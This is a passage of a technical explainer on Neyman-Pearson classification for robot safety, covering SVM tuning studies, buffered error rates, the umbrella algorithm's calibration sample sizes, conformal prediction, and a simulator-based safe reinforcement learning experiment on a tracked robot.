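score = max(false negative rate − α, 0)/α + false positive rate.

Lower scores are better, and a machine that labels everything unsafe scores 1. On the breast cancer data, the unsmoothed grid had a median score of 1.12, which is worse than labelling everything unsafe. The score is lenient towards small violations of the limit. With alpha at 10%, a machine with 11% false negatives and 20% false positives scores 0.30 and beats one that keeps the limit exactly but has 35% false positives. Davenport defends this leniency in the thesis because nobody knows the true false negative rate exactly, and because many users would accept a slight excess in return for far fewer false positives. An operator who could lose a robot may not accept that excess, so a good rank should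 not be taken as evidence that a method kept its limit.

The larger study covered 11 data sets with 140 to 1,300 training examples and 2 to 60 measurements. There were 100 splits for nine of the sets and 20 for the other two. A second round kept only a tenth of the unsafe training examples, which left about 10 in the thyroid data and 9 in the heart data. Davenport gives these average ranks for alpha = 5%, where 1 is best and 5 is worst:

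| Method | All training data | A tenth of the unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid, smoothed | 2.18 | 3.27 |
| Coordinate search over ν_u and ν_s, smoothed | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| Coordinate search including kernel width, smoothed | 2.73 | 1.64 |
| ν_u = ν_s, no shift | 2.82 | 4.45 |
| Ordinary machine, shifted offset | 5.00 | 3.73 |

Two ranks must differ by more than 1.92 to be statistically distinguishable. With all the data, the shifted machine came last on every data set. Part of that gap comes from the variant Davenport chose, which tuned the ordinary machine for alpha first and then shifted it. In his preliminary comparison on the full data, this variant did worse than both shifting a machine tuned for fewest errors and not shifting at all. The 2006 experiments shifted a machine tuned for fewest errors, and it still did clearly worse than the search over class weights.

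When unsafe examples were scarce, the full grid search no longer differed detectably from offset shifting, but the coordinate search that included the kernel width still did. Davenport and colleagues suggest that a search over fewer settings has fewer chances to pick one that looks good by luck. The scarce-data round matches robotics more closely. With nine unsafe examples, the estimated error rate changes in steps of 11 percentage points, so a setting can meet a 5% limit before smoothing only if it misclassifies none of them.

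Adding an offset shift to a machine that already had tuned class weights made the results worse in every comparison in the thesis. The shift relied on error rates measured on the training data. In 2006 the group had defended this choice by arguing that adjusting one number, with w fixed, leaves little room for overfitting. But w was fitted to the same training states, so their scores are likely to be better separated than those of new states.

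### Why the procedure can miss alpha

Training involves two approximations, which have different effects. The first is that training minimises hinge loss, while the user cares about errors. One unsafe state with a score of +4 has a slack of 5, as much as ten correctly labelled unsafe states with scores of −0.5. A few odd examples can therefore pull the boundary away from where the Neyman-Pearson rule would put it. Because step 4 counts actual errors, this need not break the limit, but the best available setting may still reject more safe states than necessary.

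The second approximation does risk breaking the limit. Choosing the best of thousands of cross-validation estimates makes the chosen setting look better than it is. In the 2010 study, Davenport and colleagues measured this effect for a related task, minimising the larger of the two error rates. The estimate for the chosen setting was too low on average on all 11 data sets, by between 1 and 17 percentage points. Smoothing reduced this bias on every data set but did not remove it. The final machine from step 5 has also never been tested on held-out states, since the estimates describe machines trained on four fifths of the data.

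The procedure has no parameter for delta, the accepted probability of an unlucky sample. In the 2006 paper, the group considered training for a stricter limit than alpha, but warned that such corrections quickly become ad hoc and may not carry over to other data sets.

### Losses closer to the error count

One way to deal with the first approximation is to use a loss that stops growing, such as the ramp loss, which equals the hinge loss up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. An unsafe state with a score of +4 then adds 1 instead of 5 to the total, which makes the total much closer to a count of errors. But such a loss isn't convex, so training may stop at a solution that no small change can improve but that isn't the best one overall. On a convex problem, any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

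Gasso, Pappaioannou and colleagues (2011), in *Batch and online learning algorithms for nonconvex Neyman-Pearson classification*, accept that difficulty and cap the false negative rate directly in the training problem. One of their two algorithms writes the nonconvex ramp loss as a difference of two convex functions, the hinge loss minus a copy of itself shifted by one unit. It replaces the subtracted function with a straight-line approximation, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. The other algorithm, for large data sets, uses stochastic gradient steps, each of which adjusts the classifier using a small part of the data. Gasso and colleagues report that both scale significantly better than the alternatives. The cap still applies to the training data, so an unrepresentative sample poses the same risk as before.

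### Buffered error rates

*Error control and Neyman–Pearson classification with buffered probability and support vectors* (December 2025) keeps the problem convex by capping a buffered false negative rate instead of the ordinary one. The buffered rate also reflects how badly the machine misclassifies unsafe states.

The buffered false negative rate is the largest share of unsafe states, counted from the highest score down, whose average score is at least zero. Suppose one of 20 unsafe states scores +3, the next three score −0.5, −1 and −1.5, and the rest score −2 or lower. The ordinary false negative rate is 1 in 20, or 5%. The top four scores average exactly zero, so the buffered rate is 20%. If the misclassified state had scored +0.5, only the top two states would count and the buffered rate would be 10%.

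The buffered rate is never below the ordinary one, so a cap on it also caps the ordinary rate on the same data. The buffered rate equals the lowest average hinge loss on unsafe states that any rescaling of the scores can achieve. Norton, Mafusalov and Uryasev (2017) had already shown in *Soft Margin Support Vector Classification as Buffered Probability Minimization* that the ordinary C-SVM is equivalent to minimising a buffered probability. The 2025 method caps the buffered false negative rate and minimises the buffered false positive rate. It works with kernels and a wide margin, and the problem reduces to a convex program, sometimes a linear one, so a standard solver can find its best solution. The 2025 paper also proves that the method is an optimal convex approximation of the original Neyman-Pearson problem.

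How much less useful this makes the classifier depends on the distribution of the scores. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, a buffered limit of 5% requires a threshold of at least 2.06, compared with 1.645 for the ordinary limit. The actual false negative rate falls to about 2%, and the machine rejects at least 52% of safe states instead of 36%. The average safe state then scores below the boundary, so the buffered false positive rate is 100% at this or any stricter threshold. Minimising that rate therefore no longer favours the most useful classifier.

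A user could loosen the buffered limit to about 12.5%, which in this example brings the ordinary rate back to 5%. The conversion would differ for other distributions, and the user would have to estimate it from the same limited set of unsafe states. The buffered limit, too, applies only to the training data. To keep the error rate within alpha with probability 1 − delta, engineers can add the held-out threshold of Tong and colleagues to any of these machines.

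## How many unsafe examples does a guaranteed bound need?

To guarantee with 95% confidence that the false negative rate is at most 5%, an engineer needs at least 59 unsafe states that were not used in training. A limit of 1% requires at least 299, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 2,995. These figures follow from the method of Tong and colleagues, which sets the threshold from the ranked scores of a calibration set, made up of held-out unsafe states reserved only for this purpose.

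### Why a threshold set at alpha fails

Suppose the calibration set has 100 unsafe states and alpha is 5%. If the threshold is set at the 95th-lowest score, five states score above it and pass as safe. The observed false negative rate is then exactly 5%, but the true rate has about a 62% chance of exceeding 5%.

Let q be the score that exactly 5% of all unsafe states exceed. Its value is unknown, but any threshold below it admits more than 5% of unsafe states. The 95th-lowest of the 100 calibration scores falls below q whenever five or fewer of those scores exceed q. The expected number is five, and the binomial distribution gives a 61.6% probability of five or fewer. With 500 calibration states, of which 25 pass, the typical excess over the 5% limit is smaller, but the probability of exceeding the limit is still about 55%.

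Raising the threshold lowers the risk. For 100 calibration states and alpha at 5%, the binomial distribution gives these values:

| Threshold at score number | Calibration states that pass | Probability that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 61.6% |
| 96 | 4 | 43.6% |
| 97 | 3 | 25.8% |
| 98 | 2 | 11.8% |
| 99 | 1 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.6% |

If delta is 5%, the engineer has to use the 99th score, and only one of the 100 unsafe states may pass.

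### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues turned this calculation into a general procedure. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classification method that produces scores.

1. Split the unsafe states at random into two halves.
2. Train any scoring classifier on one half together with all the safe states.
3. Score the n unsafe states in the other half and sort the scores, so that T(1) is the lowest and T(n) the highest.
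4. For each rank k from 1 to n, compute v(k) = Σ C(n, j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n−j), where j runs from k to n and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n.
5. Take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most delta, and label a new state safe only if its score exceeds T(k).

The proof repeats the argument about q for a general alpha, where q is the score that a share alpha of all unsafe states exceed. The true false negative rate is above alpha only if T(k) lies below q, which requires at least k of the n calibration scores to lie below q. Each score lies below q with probability 1 − alpha, independently of the others, so the number below q follows a binomial distribution and v(k) is the probability that this number is k or more. Step 5 takes the smallest acceptable rank because a lower threshold admits more safe states.

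If scores can tie, v(k) is an upper bound on the risk rather than its exact value. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, often produces ties when its score is the share of trees that vote "safe".

The proof does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the classifier is. A classifier that scored states at random would also stay within the limit, but it would admit safe and unsafe states at the same rate. Better training therefore lowers only the false positive rate.

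The proof assumes that the calibration states are independent of the training data and of one another. It also requires that the labels be correct and that the unsafe states the robot meets later come from the same distribution. Tong and colleagues list the need for independent, identically distributed states as a limitation of the algorithm.

### The smallest sufficient sample

The highest threshold the algorithm can choose is T(n), the top score in the calibration set, which no calibration state exceeds. It fails only if all n scores lie below q, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n. If this is larger than delta, no lower rank will do either. The calibration set must therefore satisfy

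n ≥ log(delta) / log(1 − alpha).

Rounded up, the formula gives:

| Alpha | Delta = 10% | Delta = 5% | Delta = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Tong and colleagues list the minimum number of examples as 45 for alpha = 10% with delta = 5%, and 29 for alpha = 5% with delta = 10%. But their formula gives 29 for the first case and 45 for the second.

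At delta = 5%, the minimum number of unsafe states is close to 3 divided by alpha, so halving alpha roughly doubles it. Reducing delta by the same factor has a much smaller effect. With alpha at 5%, reducing delta from 5% to one in a million raises the minimum from 59 to 270.

An engineer can also solve the formula for the strictest limit that n unsafe examples support, which is 1 − delta^(1/n). The heart data in Davenport and colleagues' scarce-data experiments had nine unsafe training examples. If all nine had gone into a calibration set, the strictest limit at delta = 5% would have been about 28%.

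By comparison, Rigollet and Tong's safety margin is unusable with fewer than about 56,000 unsafe examples at the same alpha and delta. Their margin has to hold for every classifier in a family at once, because training chooses among them on the same data. The umbrella algorithm finishes training before calibration starts, and it uses the calibration states only to set the classifier's threshold.

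The minimum of 59 does not include the unsafe states used in training, so with the default half-and-half split the engineer needs 118 in all. The 59 calibration states must also be independent, so 59 readings from one fall off a pallet do not qualify. A robot would have to reach an unsafe state on 59 separate occasions for calibration alone, which is a strong reason to take unsafe states from a simulator, even though its labels can be wrong.

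### How a larger calibration set helps

With 59 unsafe states in the calibration set, the highest-scoring one sets the boundary, so one unusual state can keep the robot out of much of the safe terrain. The second-highest score can set the boundary only when the set has at least 93 unsafe states, and the third-highest only when it has at least 124.

On average, a threshold at rank k has a population false negative rate of (n − k + 1)/(n + 1). The next table applies this formula to alpha = delta = 5%. Its last column shows the share of safe states rejected, in the earlier example with two normal distributions, by a classifier whose false negative rate equals this average.

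| Unsafe calibration states | States that may pass | Average true false negative rate | Safe states rejected at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 55% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 52% |
| 250 | 6 | 2.8% | 47% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.4% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 41% |
| Distributions fully known | – | 5.0% | 36% |

The guarantee is equally valid in every row, but with few calibration states the engineer has to aim for an error rate well below alpha, which keeps the robot out of some safe terrain.

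### Results in simulations and on patient data

The obvious threshold had failed on about half of the 1,000 data sets drawn from the two normal distributions. Tong and colleagues ran the algorithm on the same data sets with alpha and delta both set to 5%, and at least 95% of the classifiers stayed within the limit.

A second simulation used two models with three measurements per example, 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples from each model, and six types of classifier. With a single random split, between 2.0% and 3.6% of the classifiers broke the 5% limit, and the average false negative rate was about 2.8%. The theory predicts these results. About half the examples were unsafe, and half of those, roughly 250, were used for calibration. With six of them allowed to pass, v(k) is 3.1% and the expected false negative rate is 7/251, or 2.8%.

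The support vector machine exceeded the limit in 3.0% of data sets from one model and 3.4% from the other. In the second model, both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, so a flat boundary is ideal. Linear discriminant analysis, which is designed for this situation, rejected 19% of safe examples on average, while the support vector machine rejected 34%. The two methods exceeded the limit equally often. A classifier that knew the true distributions would have rejected about 12%. Most of the gap between 12% and 19% comes from the cautious threshold, since even a perfect scorer would reject about 18% at a false negative rate of 2.8%.

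Users can repeat the random split several times and let the resulting classifiers vote. With 15 splits, the support vector machine exceeded the limit in 0.5% of data sets from either model, and the share of safe examples it rejected fell by up to one percentage point. The proof covers a single split, so the evidence for voting comes from simulations.

Tong and colleagues also used 43,827 gene measurements to classify 498 samples of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, as high-risk or not. A false negative here is a high-risk sample that the classifier labels as lower-risk. They set both alpha and delta to 10%. They repeatedly trained on three quarters of the samples and tested on the rest, each time with both the umbrella threshold and a threshold that misclassified 10% of the high-risk training samples.

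| Classifier | Threshold | Average false negative rate | Splits above 10% | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | Training data | 20.5% | 94% | 1.3% |
| Penalised logistic regression | Umbrella | 4.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| Random forest | Training data | 53.2% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Random forest | Umbrella | 5.1% | 11% | 12.9% |
| Naive Bayes | Training data | 10.9% | 57% | 18.3% |
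| Naive Bayes | Umbrella | 1.9% | 4% | 76.3% |

The random forest shows most clearly why calibration states must stay out of training. It fits its training data so closely that a threshold that lets through a tenth of the high-risk training samples lets through more than half of new high-risk samples. With the umbrella threshold, the random forest's 11% is slightly above delta, but each test set contained only about 44 high-risk samples, so the measured rates scatter around the true ones.

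### Choosing alpha when unsafe examples are rare

A user who has not fixed alpha can compare how different limits would affect the false positive rate. Tong and colleagues propose the NP-ROC band, a plot for this comparison. For every rank k, they compute the smallest alpha that the rank guarantees with confidence 1 − delta. They then use held-out safe examples to find upper and lower bounds on the false positive rate at that rank's threshold.

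They tried the plot on data from the Early Warning Project, which forecasts mass killings by states. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded such a killing. With 30 of these in the calibration set and delta at 10%, the method cannot guarantee an alpha below 7.4%. For a random forest, the band suggested that forecasters who want a false positive rate of at most 40% would need an alpha of about 20%.

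The confidence level applies to an alpha that the user fixed beforehand. If the user instead picks a favourable point after looking at the whole band, the calibration data influence the choice and the confidence level no longer strictly holds.

### A parametric rule for small samples

The minimum sample size can rule out the umbrella algorithm. In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) give the example of a lung cancer data set with 181 patients, 31 of whom have mesothelioma. If mesothelioma is the class a doctor must not miss, and alpha and delta are both 5%, the calibration set would need almost twice as many mesothelioma patients as the data contain.

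Their alternative assumes that the measurements in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, meaning that they vary and correlate in the same way in both classes. A linear score is then also normally distributed. If its mean and standard deviation among unsafe states were known, the threshold for alpha = 5% would simply be the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. Because both have to be estimated, the method replaces them with cautious upper bounds:

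threshold = m + t·S/√n + z·√V.

Here m and S are the mean and standard deviation of the n calibration scores, and t is the value that a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − delta. The first two terms together bound the true mean from above. The number z is 1.645 for alpha = 5%, and V is an upper bound on the variance of the score. Both classes have the same covariance, so the safe states also help estimate V, which is one reason the rule can work with few unsafe states.

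The proof of the bound on V requires the total number of training examples to be large enough. Tong and colleagues concede that nobody can check this condition, but in many of their simulations the bound held almost always, even with moderate sample sizes.

One study compared the umbrella and parametric thresholds on 118 breast cancer samples, 75 of them in the class to be protected, with 22,215 gene measurements per sample. A third of the samples served as test data, and delta, the allowed probability of exceeding the error limit alpha, was 10%. At alpha = 5% to 8%, the umbrella algorithm had too few calibration samples to produce a classifier. The parametric rule exceeded the limit in 1.5% to 2.9% of the random splits, and its false positive rate fell from 66% at alpha = 5% to 57% at alpha = 8%. At alpha = 9%, the umbrella algorithm could produce a classifier, and its false positive rate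 was 45%, compared with 54% for the parametric rule.

When the score depends on many measurements, V tends to be far too large, so the parametric rule rejects many safe examples unnecessarily. In one simulation with 2,000 measurements, 300 examples per class and alpha at 10%, the parametric rule rejected 82% of safe examples, while the umbrella threshold with the same type of score rejected 25%. Tong and colleagues therefore still recommend the umbrella algorithm when there are enough calibration states and the score uses more than a few measurements.

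The normality assumption is also hard to defend for robots. A tracked robot can topple forwards, slide sideways or get stuck on its belly, and these failures are likely to form separate clusters of unsafe states. If a single normal distribution fits those states badly, the parametric rule's guarantee no longer holds, but the umbrella algorithm's still does.

The same paper looks at how to divide scarce unsafe examples between training and calibration. Tong and colleagues try nine proportions from 10% to 90%, estimate the false positive rate for each by cross-validation, and keep the proportion with the lowest rate. In simulations, this reduced false positives more than voting over several splits did. When unsafe examples were scarce, a larger share of them tended to go into calibration. However, the researchers acknowledge that choosing the proportion afresh on every data set breaks the guarantee.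 They assume that the user chooses it on one data set and keeps it for all later ones, which an engineer with only one data set cannot do.

### Images and other arrays

Some data come as arrays with two or more dimensions, called tensors, such as a height map of the terrain in front of a robot. Liu, Chen and colleagues adapted the method to such data in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (December 2025). They applied it to chemical screening, where a false negative is a harmful compound that the classifier labels harmless. They turned each molecule into an array that describes its structure at several scales.

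Liu and colleagues offer a linear score for normally distributed arrays and a neural network that compresses each dimension of the array before classifying it. They say existing tensor neural networks may exceed the desired error limit in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy is high. Both new methods set their threshold with the umbrella algorithm. Its proof involves only the scores, so the minimum sample size is the same for arrays as for a list of two numbers.

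Liu and colleagues print the threshold formula with α and 1 − α interchanged, so anyone implementing it should use the formula from the original source. With 100 unsafe calibration states and α and δ both at 5%, the printed version selects the 10th score instead of the 99th, and 90 of the 100 unsafe states would pass as safe.

### The link to conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out examples to attach error guarantees to the output of any model. Its one-sided form, applied to unsafe states, sorts the calibration scores exactly as the umbrella algorithm does but chooses a different rank:

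k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If a new unsafe state and the n calibration states all come independently from the same distribution, the new state is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 states. It therefore scores above T(k) with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most alpha.

With 100 calibration states and alpha at 5%, this gives rank 96, so four states pass and the average false negative rate is 5/101, or just under 5%. The average is over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For the one set the engineer did collect, the earlier table gives a 43.6% probability that the true rate is above 5%. Liu and colleagues also object to controlling the error only on average, because they say it can leave a chance of around 50% that the true error exceeds the target.

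More data do not remove this risk. With 1,000 calibration states, the true rate still exceeds 5% about 48% of the time, but it stays closer to 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points instead of 2.1.

The average guarantee needs fewer examples, 19 instead of 59 at alpha = 5%. But with 19 states and the threshold at the highest score, the true rate has a 38% chance of exceeding 5%. An average may be good enough for a manufacturer that calibrates each of a thousand robots on a separate sample and cares about the total number of accidents. The operator of a single robot depends on one calibration set, so the guarantee with a stated delta fits better there.

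An engineer can switch between the two guarantees by changing only the rank. With 100 calibration states, a conformal method set to an average rate of 2% uses rank 99, the same threshold the umbrella algorithm gives for alpha = delta = 5%.

### Scalable classifiers

Engineers have also applied this kind of ranking to support vector machines with an adjustable boundary. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) defines a scalable classifier as one with an extra parameter ρ, where increasing ρ shrinks the safety region. Each state's label flips from safe to unsafe at one value of ρ. That value acts as the state's score, and the chosen ρ acts as the threshold. In a support vector machine, changing ρ shifts the offset b.

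To set ρ, they draw a calibration set of n states, with safe and unsafe states in their natural proportions. They choose a whole number r such that, in n draws that each succeed with probability ε, the chance of fewer than r successes is at most δ. Then they set ρ to the r-th highest score among the unsafe calibration states. The umbrella algorithm uses the same binomial calculation, but there n counts only the unsafe calibration states.

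This difference changes what the limit means. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − delta,

Pr(a state is unsafe and lies in the safety region) ≤ ε.

In the text, Carlevaro and colleagues describe this as the probability that a state is unsafe given that it lies in the region, which is a different quantity. Neither is the false negative rate. The earlier example of 1,000 states on rubble, where the region included 10 of the 200 unsafe ones, keeps the three apart:

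| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all states that are unsafe and in the region (limited by the theorem) | 10/1,000 | 1% |
| Share of the region that is unsafe | 10/490 | 2% |
| False negative rate | 10/200 | 5% |

On this rubble, a limit of ε = 5% would allow a false negative rate of 25%. To lower that rate to 5%, the engineer has to set ε to 1%, which requires knowing that 20% of states are unsafe. The lower limit also does not reduce the number of unsafe examples needed, because with δ at 5% it requires at least 299 calibration states, of which about 60 will be unsafe.

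The difference matters most when unsafe states are rare. With 100 calibration states and ε and δ both at 5%, r is 2. If the calibration set contains fewer than two unsafe states, the method puts every possible state in the safety region, so the false negative rate is 100% and the robot is allowed to drive anywhere. This is still consistent with the theorem, since so few unsafe states suggest that they make up less than 5% of the total.

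A small safety region can also cause problems. If the region contains only 2% of all states, half of it could be unsafe without exceeding a 1% limit.

An engineer who wants to limit the false negative rate can run the same procedure on a calibration set that contains only unsafe states. The probability in the theorem then becomes the false negative rate, and the procedure reduces to the umbrella algorithm. Carlevaro and colleagues allow the calibration set to follow a different distribution from the training set, but stress that the guarantee applies only to the calibration distribution. Their test used 20,000 simulated braking manoeuvres by lines of closely spaced vehicles, so a bound calibrated on these data applies to the mix of speeds, distances and braking forces that the simulator produced.

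### Comparing many settings on one calibration set

Carlevaro and colleagues also show how to choose among several classifiers without losing the guarantee. If an engineer calibrates m classifiers on the same states, the probability that at least one breaks the limit is at most m times the probability for a single one. Calibrating each with delta/m therefore keeps all m within the limit with probability at least 1 − delta. The engineer can then pick whichever classifier admits the most safe states.

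One example compared 27 settings of a related method that encloses the safe states in a sphere. With ε at 5%, δ at one in a million and 2,064 calibration points, the setting that admitted the most safe points weighted errors on unsafe examples nine times as heavily as errors on safe ones.

The same correction works for the umbrella algorithm and adds relatively few examples, because the minimum sample grows only with the logarithm of m. With alpha and delta at 5%, comparing 27 settings raises the minimum from 59 to 123 unsafe calibration states. Choosing among nine ways of splitting the data, as in the parametric paper, requires 102. The full grid of Davenport and colleagues, with 125,000 settings for a support vector machine, would need only 288 states, provided none of them had been used to train any of the machines.

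## How was the method proposed for search-and-rescue robots?

In 2015, Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda proposed using a cautious simulator to supply an initial set of safe cases and then a Neyman-Pearson support vector machine to enlarge it. A year later, the Prague group published an experiment with a real robot in which they used only the simulator to determine what was safe. The experiment tested the initial set and how a robot can learn within it, but not the enlargement.

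### The 2015 proposal

The abstract of *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Real Unstructured Environments* describes a robot working in an unknown environment with imprecise sensor data. A simulator, possibly together with hand-made examples, provides the "core" of the robot's safety function.

The classifier can accept some of the safe states that the simulator rejects, but only at the risk of accepting unsafe ones too. If 200 states are truly unsafe, the simulator should accept none of them, while a classifier that just meets a limit of alpha = 5% accepts ten.

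The abstract contains no value for alpha, no list of the measurements that describe a state, and no results. It also does not specify how the states that the simulator rejects are labeled for training. If engineers label every rejected state as unsafe, the classifier learns from the same labels it is supposed to correct.

The nine-page paper appeared at a small annual meeting of computer vision groups from Graz, Ljubljana, Prague and Vienna. According to the publisher's page for the *Proceedings of the 20th Computer Vision Winter Workshop* (2015), the groups meet to share new ideas and to give doctoral students conference experience.

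Pecka's thesis proposal, *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2016), made the idea part of a larger plan. He divided the problem into two parts, building a safety classifier and using it during learning without making the learning slow or unstable. Most existing methods that would suit field robots need a precise model of the system, which he considered very difficult or even impossible to obtain from sensor data in an unknown environment. The proposal lists the group's earlier classifier, built with a cautious simulator, as work on the first part and its modified policy search as work on the second.

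### How to make a simulator cautious

Pecka and colleagues describe several ways to make a simulator cautious. For a simple system, the safety check can be a single equation. For a complex one, engineers can use standard physics software and either build caution into it or add caution from outside. To add it from outside, they put noise on the inputs and outputs, try several values of each uncertain parameter, and take the worst outcome as the result.

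When the tracks' grip is uncertain, for example, this protects the robot only if the real grip behaves no worse than one of the values the engineers tried.

Trying every combination quickly takes a lot of computation. With five uncertain parameters and three values for each, one policy needs 243 simulated runs. Pecka's group applies the worst-case treatment only to unknown parameters with a very large influence and estimates the rest by hand.

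Noise also increases the number of runs needed to detect a dangerous policy. If a policy has a 10% chance of toppling the robot in each noisy run, the robot has a 35% chance of completing ten independent runs without a fall. With 50 runs, that chance drops to about 0.5%.

The group's own simulator ran on the Open Dynamics Engine, a program for fast, approximate physics. It modelled the tracks much like conveyor belts, without deformation, and the body as boxes and cylinders. The group estimated weights, centres of mass and friction by hand, and stressed that these estimates must be precise enough for the simulator to count as cautious.

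They also require the simulator to be able to represent all the important interactions, because no choice of parameters can make up for a missing one. If every simulated slab is fixed to the ground, for instance, no friction coefficient will make one tip over under the robot. The 2016 paper does not compare the simulator's labels with a set of real unsafe runs, so the zero false negative rate is a design requirement, not a measurement. Pecka and Svoboda had already conceded in a 2014 overview of safe exploration that absolute safety is apparently unachievable in a continuous and random world, according to the abstract in *Mgr. Martin Pecka, Ph.D*, the Czech Technical University in Prague's list of his publications.

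### Learning under a safety constraint

The 2016 experiment used the simulator itself as the safety function. The paper cites the 2015 work as the source of the simulator but does not mention the Neyman-Pearson classifier.

The simulator evaluated whole policies instead of single states. A simulated run, or rollout, received a safety value S of 0 if the robot toppled, decelerated too sharply on hitting the ground or an obstacle, or struck something with a delicate part such as a sensor. Otherwise S was 1.

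The learning method is called constrained relative entropy policy search. It keeps a probability distribution over the six numbers that define a flipper policy and improves this distribution step by step:

1. Draw about 150 policies from the current distribution.
2. Run each one in the simulator and record its reward R and its safety S.
3. Give each policy a weight that rises with its reward and falls if it was unsafe.
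4. Build a new distribution from the weighted policies and repeat.

The new distribution should have the highest possible expected reward, subject to two limits. It may not differ too much from the old one, and the expected share of unsafe policies must stay below a value that the user sets. Since the experiment used only one obstacle, the weight of policy i simplifies to

weight ∝ exp((R_i − λ(1 − S_i))/η).

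Here λ is the penalty for being unsafe, and η controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The algorithm calculates both from the current batch of rollouts. With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.25, for example, a safe policy with a reward of 0.7 gets about 3.3 times the weight of an unsafe policy with a reward of 0.9. Without the penalty, the unsafe policy would get about 2.2 times the weight of the safe one.

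This resembles the choice between a Neyman-Pearson limit and fixed penalties for misclassification. The user states how much danger is acceptable, and the algorithm works out how heavily to penalize it. An earlier method from Prague, Adaptive Traversability, instead added up five rewards and penalties, including a safety penalty that people assigned by hand. Pecka and colleagues object that it is usually unclear how to weight such terms. They add that a separate safety constraint simplifies learning and can be used for several tasks.

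The limit in the policy search is a different quantity from alpha. Suppose 50 of 150 sampled policies are truly unsafe, and an imperfect simulator rejects 48 of these along with 12 safe ones. It passes the other 90, so the mean safety is 60%, while the false negative rate is 2 out of 50, or 4%. Better sampling raises the mean safety but doesn't make the simulator's labels more reliable.

The group first tried the method on an artificial problem where a single number defined the policy. The reward peaked at 0, but only values above 0.5 were safe. They drew 1,000 samples from a normal distribution centred on 0.3. A little over a third of these would normally be safe, and the group required an expected safety of at least 60%. The reweighted samples had an average safety of 60.6%.

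The constraint printed in the paper sets a maximum share of unsafe policies, but the text uses the same number as the minimum share of safe ones. Entering 0.8 in the formula would therefore allow up to 80% of policies to be unsafe. Anyone implementing the method with a safety target of 80% would need to enter 0.2.

### The pallet experiment

The robot drove forward at constant speed while the policy moved the flippers. A bad policy left the robot stuck in front of the pallet and received a low reward. The group ran the search from different starting policies, generally with a safety target of 0.8, so at least 80% of sampled policies should be safe. Two comparison runs had no safety constraint.

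Each search took 10 to 30 iterations. The reward rose to its final level in roughly the first ten. The algorithm then kept the reward at that level while optimizing for a higher share of safe policies, but this share stayed below 0.8 most of the time.

Pecka and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the safe set. The robot can get over the pallet safely by using its flippers in several different ways, so the safe policies do not form a single bell-shaped cluster. A normal distribution that covers two separate clusters also covers the policies between them, which may be unsafe. The group achieved higher safety with importance sampling, which draws new policies from the weighted samples without first fitting a normal distribution to them. One search that started close to a local maximum of safety did stay above the target, but its reward rose very slowly.

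Missing the 80% target for safe policies did not send unsafe policies to the real robot, because the group checked each policy again in simulation before a real run. They drew policies from the final distribution, discarded those that failed the check and continued until ten had passed. If 60% of policies pass, this takes about 17 draws on average, compared with 12 or 13 at 80%, so a low share of safe policies adds simulation time.

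The real runs corrected the simulator's estimates of the reward. The group ran two batches of ten policies and updated the distribution after each batch, without reusing the simulated rewards, which might be biased.

| Iteration | Where the policies ran | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Simulator | 0.80 ± 0.01 |
| 30 | Real robot | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| 31 | Real robot | 0.85 ± 0.05 |

The first real batch earned less reward than the simulator predicted, and the second earned more than the best result in simulation. Each batch had only ten runs, and the first had a spread of 0.10, so the table is modest evidence of improvement. It does show why real data on reward are still needed when a simulator is conservative about safety.

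The group also compared the learned policy with one from Adaptive Traversability, whose training required a large hand-labelled dataset. Over ten runs with each method, the pitch-angle distributions were essentially the same, and the learned policy did not produce more dangerous accelerations. Ten runs are too few to show much about rare hard impacts.

### What the real runs can say about errors

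Pecka and colleagues conclude that the learning process itself was safe. If none of the 20 real learning runs was unsafe and the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the share of unsafe runs among policies that passed the check is about 14%. This limit applies only to one pallet and to policies from a promising area where the search had already concentrated.

The runs do not give a false negative rate. Estimating one requires policies known to be unsafe on the real robot, but the robot ran only policies that had passed the simulator's check.

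For the same reason, nobody knows how many of the rejected policies were safe. The group argues that the simulator did not restrict the robot too much, because the robot still reached good rewards. But the group also took the higher reward of one unconstrained search as a sign that the best policies are unsafe. That judgement came from the simulator, so some of the fast crossings might have been harmless on the real pallet. A Neyman-Pearson classifier might recover those cases.

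The policy search would have produced enough simulated examples to calibrate a Neyman-Pearson classifier. At a mean safety of 60%, an iteration with 150 rollouts contains about 60 unsafe ones, just above the minimum of 59 for calibration with alpha and delta at 5%. An engineer could treat each set of six policy numbers as one item to classify, and the draws within an iteration are independent. However, the resulting error limit would apply to the simulator's labels and to that iteration's distribution, which the next update changes.

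It would also refer to a single pallet. The algorithm can take a description of the task as input, such as an obstacle's height, but the group set this input to zero to keep the experiment simple and comparable with the earlier method, and left an experiment that uses it for future work. A classifier for a collapsed building would need such information, because flipper settings that carry a robot over a pallet may topple the robot on a tilted slab.

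### Later work in Prague

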